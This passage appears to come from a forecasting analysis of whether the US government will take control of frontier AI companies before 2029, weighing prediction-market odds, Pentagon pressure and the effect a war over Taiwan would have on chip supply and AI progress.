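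- Emil Michael of the Pentagon vowed in October to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.
- Washington owns shares in 40 companies, Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reported in November. It became Intel's largest shareholder with a 9.9 per cent stake, and paid for much of it with grants it had already promised the company.

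Forecasts of a government takeover are weak evidence. Kalshi, a prediction market, lets people bet on whether the US government will take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price implied a 37 per cent chance on 18 March, according to PredictMarketCap, and 40 per cent in June, according to Octagon AI. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by then. Each contract pays one dollar if the bet is right, so one person with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price.

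In November 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 82 people on the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of government control before 2029 at 20 per cent (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). If the risk is the same every year, that is equivalent to about 13 per cent over two years, and Kalshi's 40 per cent to about 25 per cent. The one-in-five estimate lies between these two figures.

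Neither question covers a merged project to build AGI. Control of one small company would be enough for a yes, so a project that absorbed the main developers must be less likely, probably under one in ten by the end of 2028. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) comes closer because it covers "soft nationalization". The forecast was a 75 per cent chance for at least one frontier company, but only three people had answered.

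The same page also shows a forecast of a 36 per cent chance that the government will require security clearances for lead researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. Such a rule would be one of the best early signs of a national project, because the government would be deciding who could do the work. A defence budget that paid for frontier training runs would be another. Talk of a Manhattan Project is an unreliable sign, because some commentators already use the phrase for the Genesis Mission, as in *AI is Trump’s Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026).

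### War over Taiwan

A war or blockade would make most of the other events more likely. Officials would fear theft more and have an emergency to justify using the Defense Production Act. Courts might also give them more freedom, as the D.C. Circuit did during the war with Iran.

The war with Iran did not stop developers from cooperating, but Iran is not a serious competitor in AI, so pausing development would not have helped it. In a war with China, a company that delayed a model could be accused of helping the other side. American developers might still share security warnings with each other, much as American physicists agreed to keep uranium research secret in 1940, but they would probably stop exchanging safety research with China.

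Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war could slow AI development by itself. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods contribute equally to progress, so progress would fall to about half its normal speed if developers could get no new chips. That slowdown would be much larger than any that companies have accepted voluntarily. The shortage would also make existing chips more valuable, giving the government a strong reason to decide who could use them.

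The United States and China were still negotiating over AI in November 2026. The first sign of a crisis over Taiwan might be Chinese ships staying after a military exercise and inspecting cargo bound for the island. Chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the economic shock, but they take years to build. The planned hotline for AI incidents could help sooner if both governments kept answering it during the crisis.
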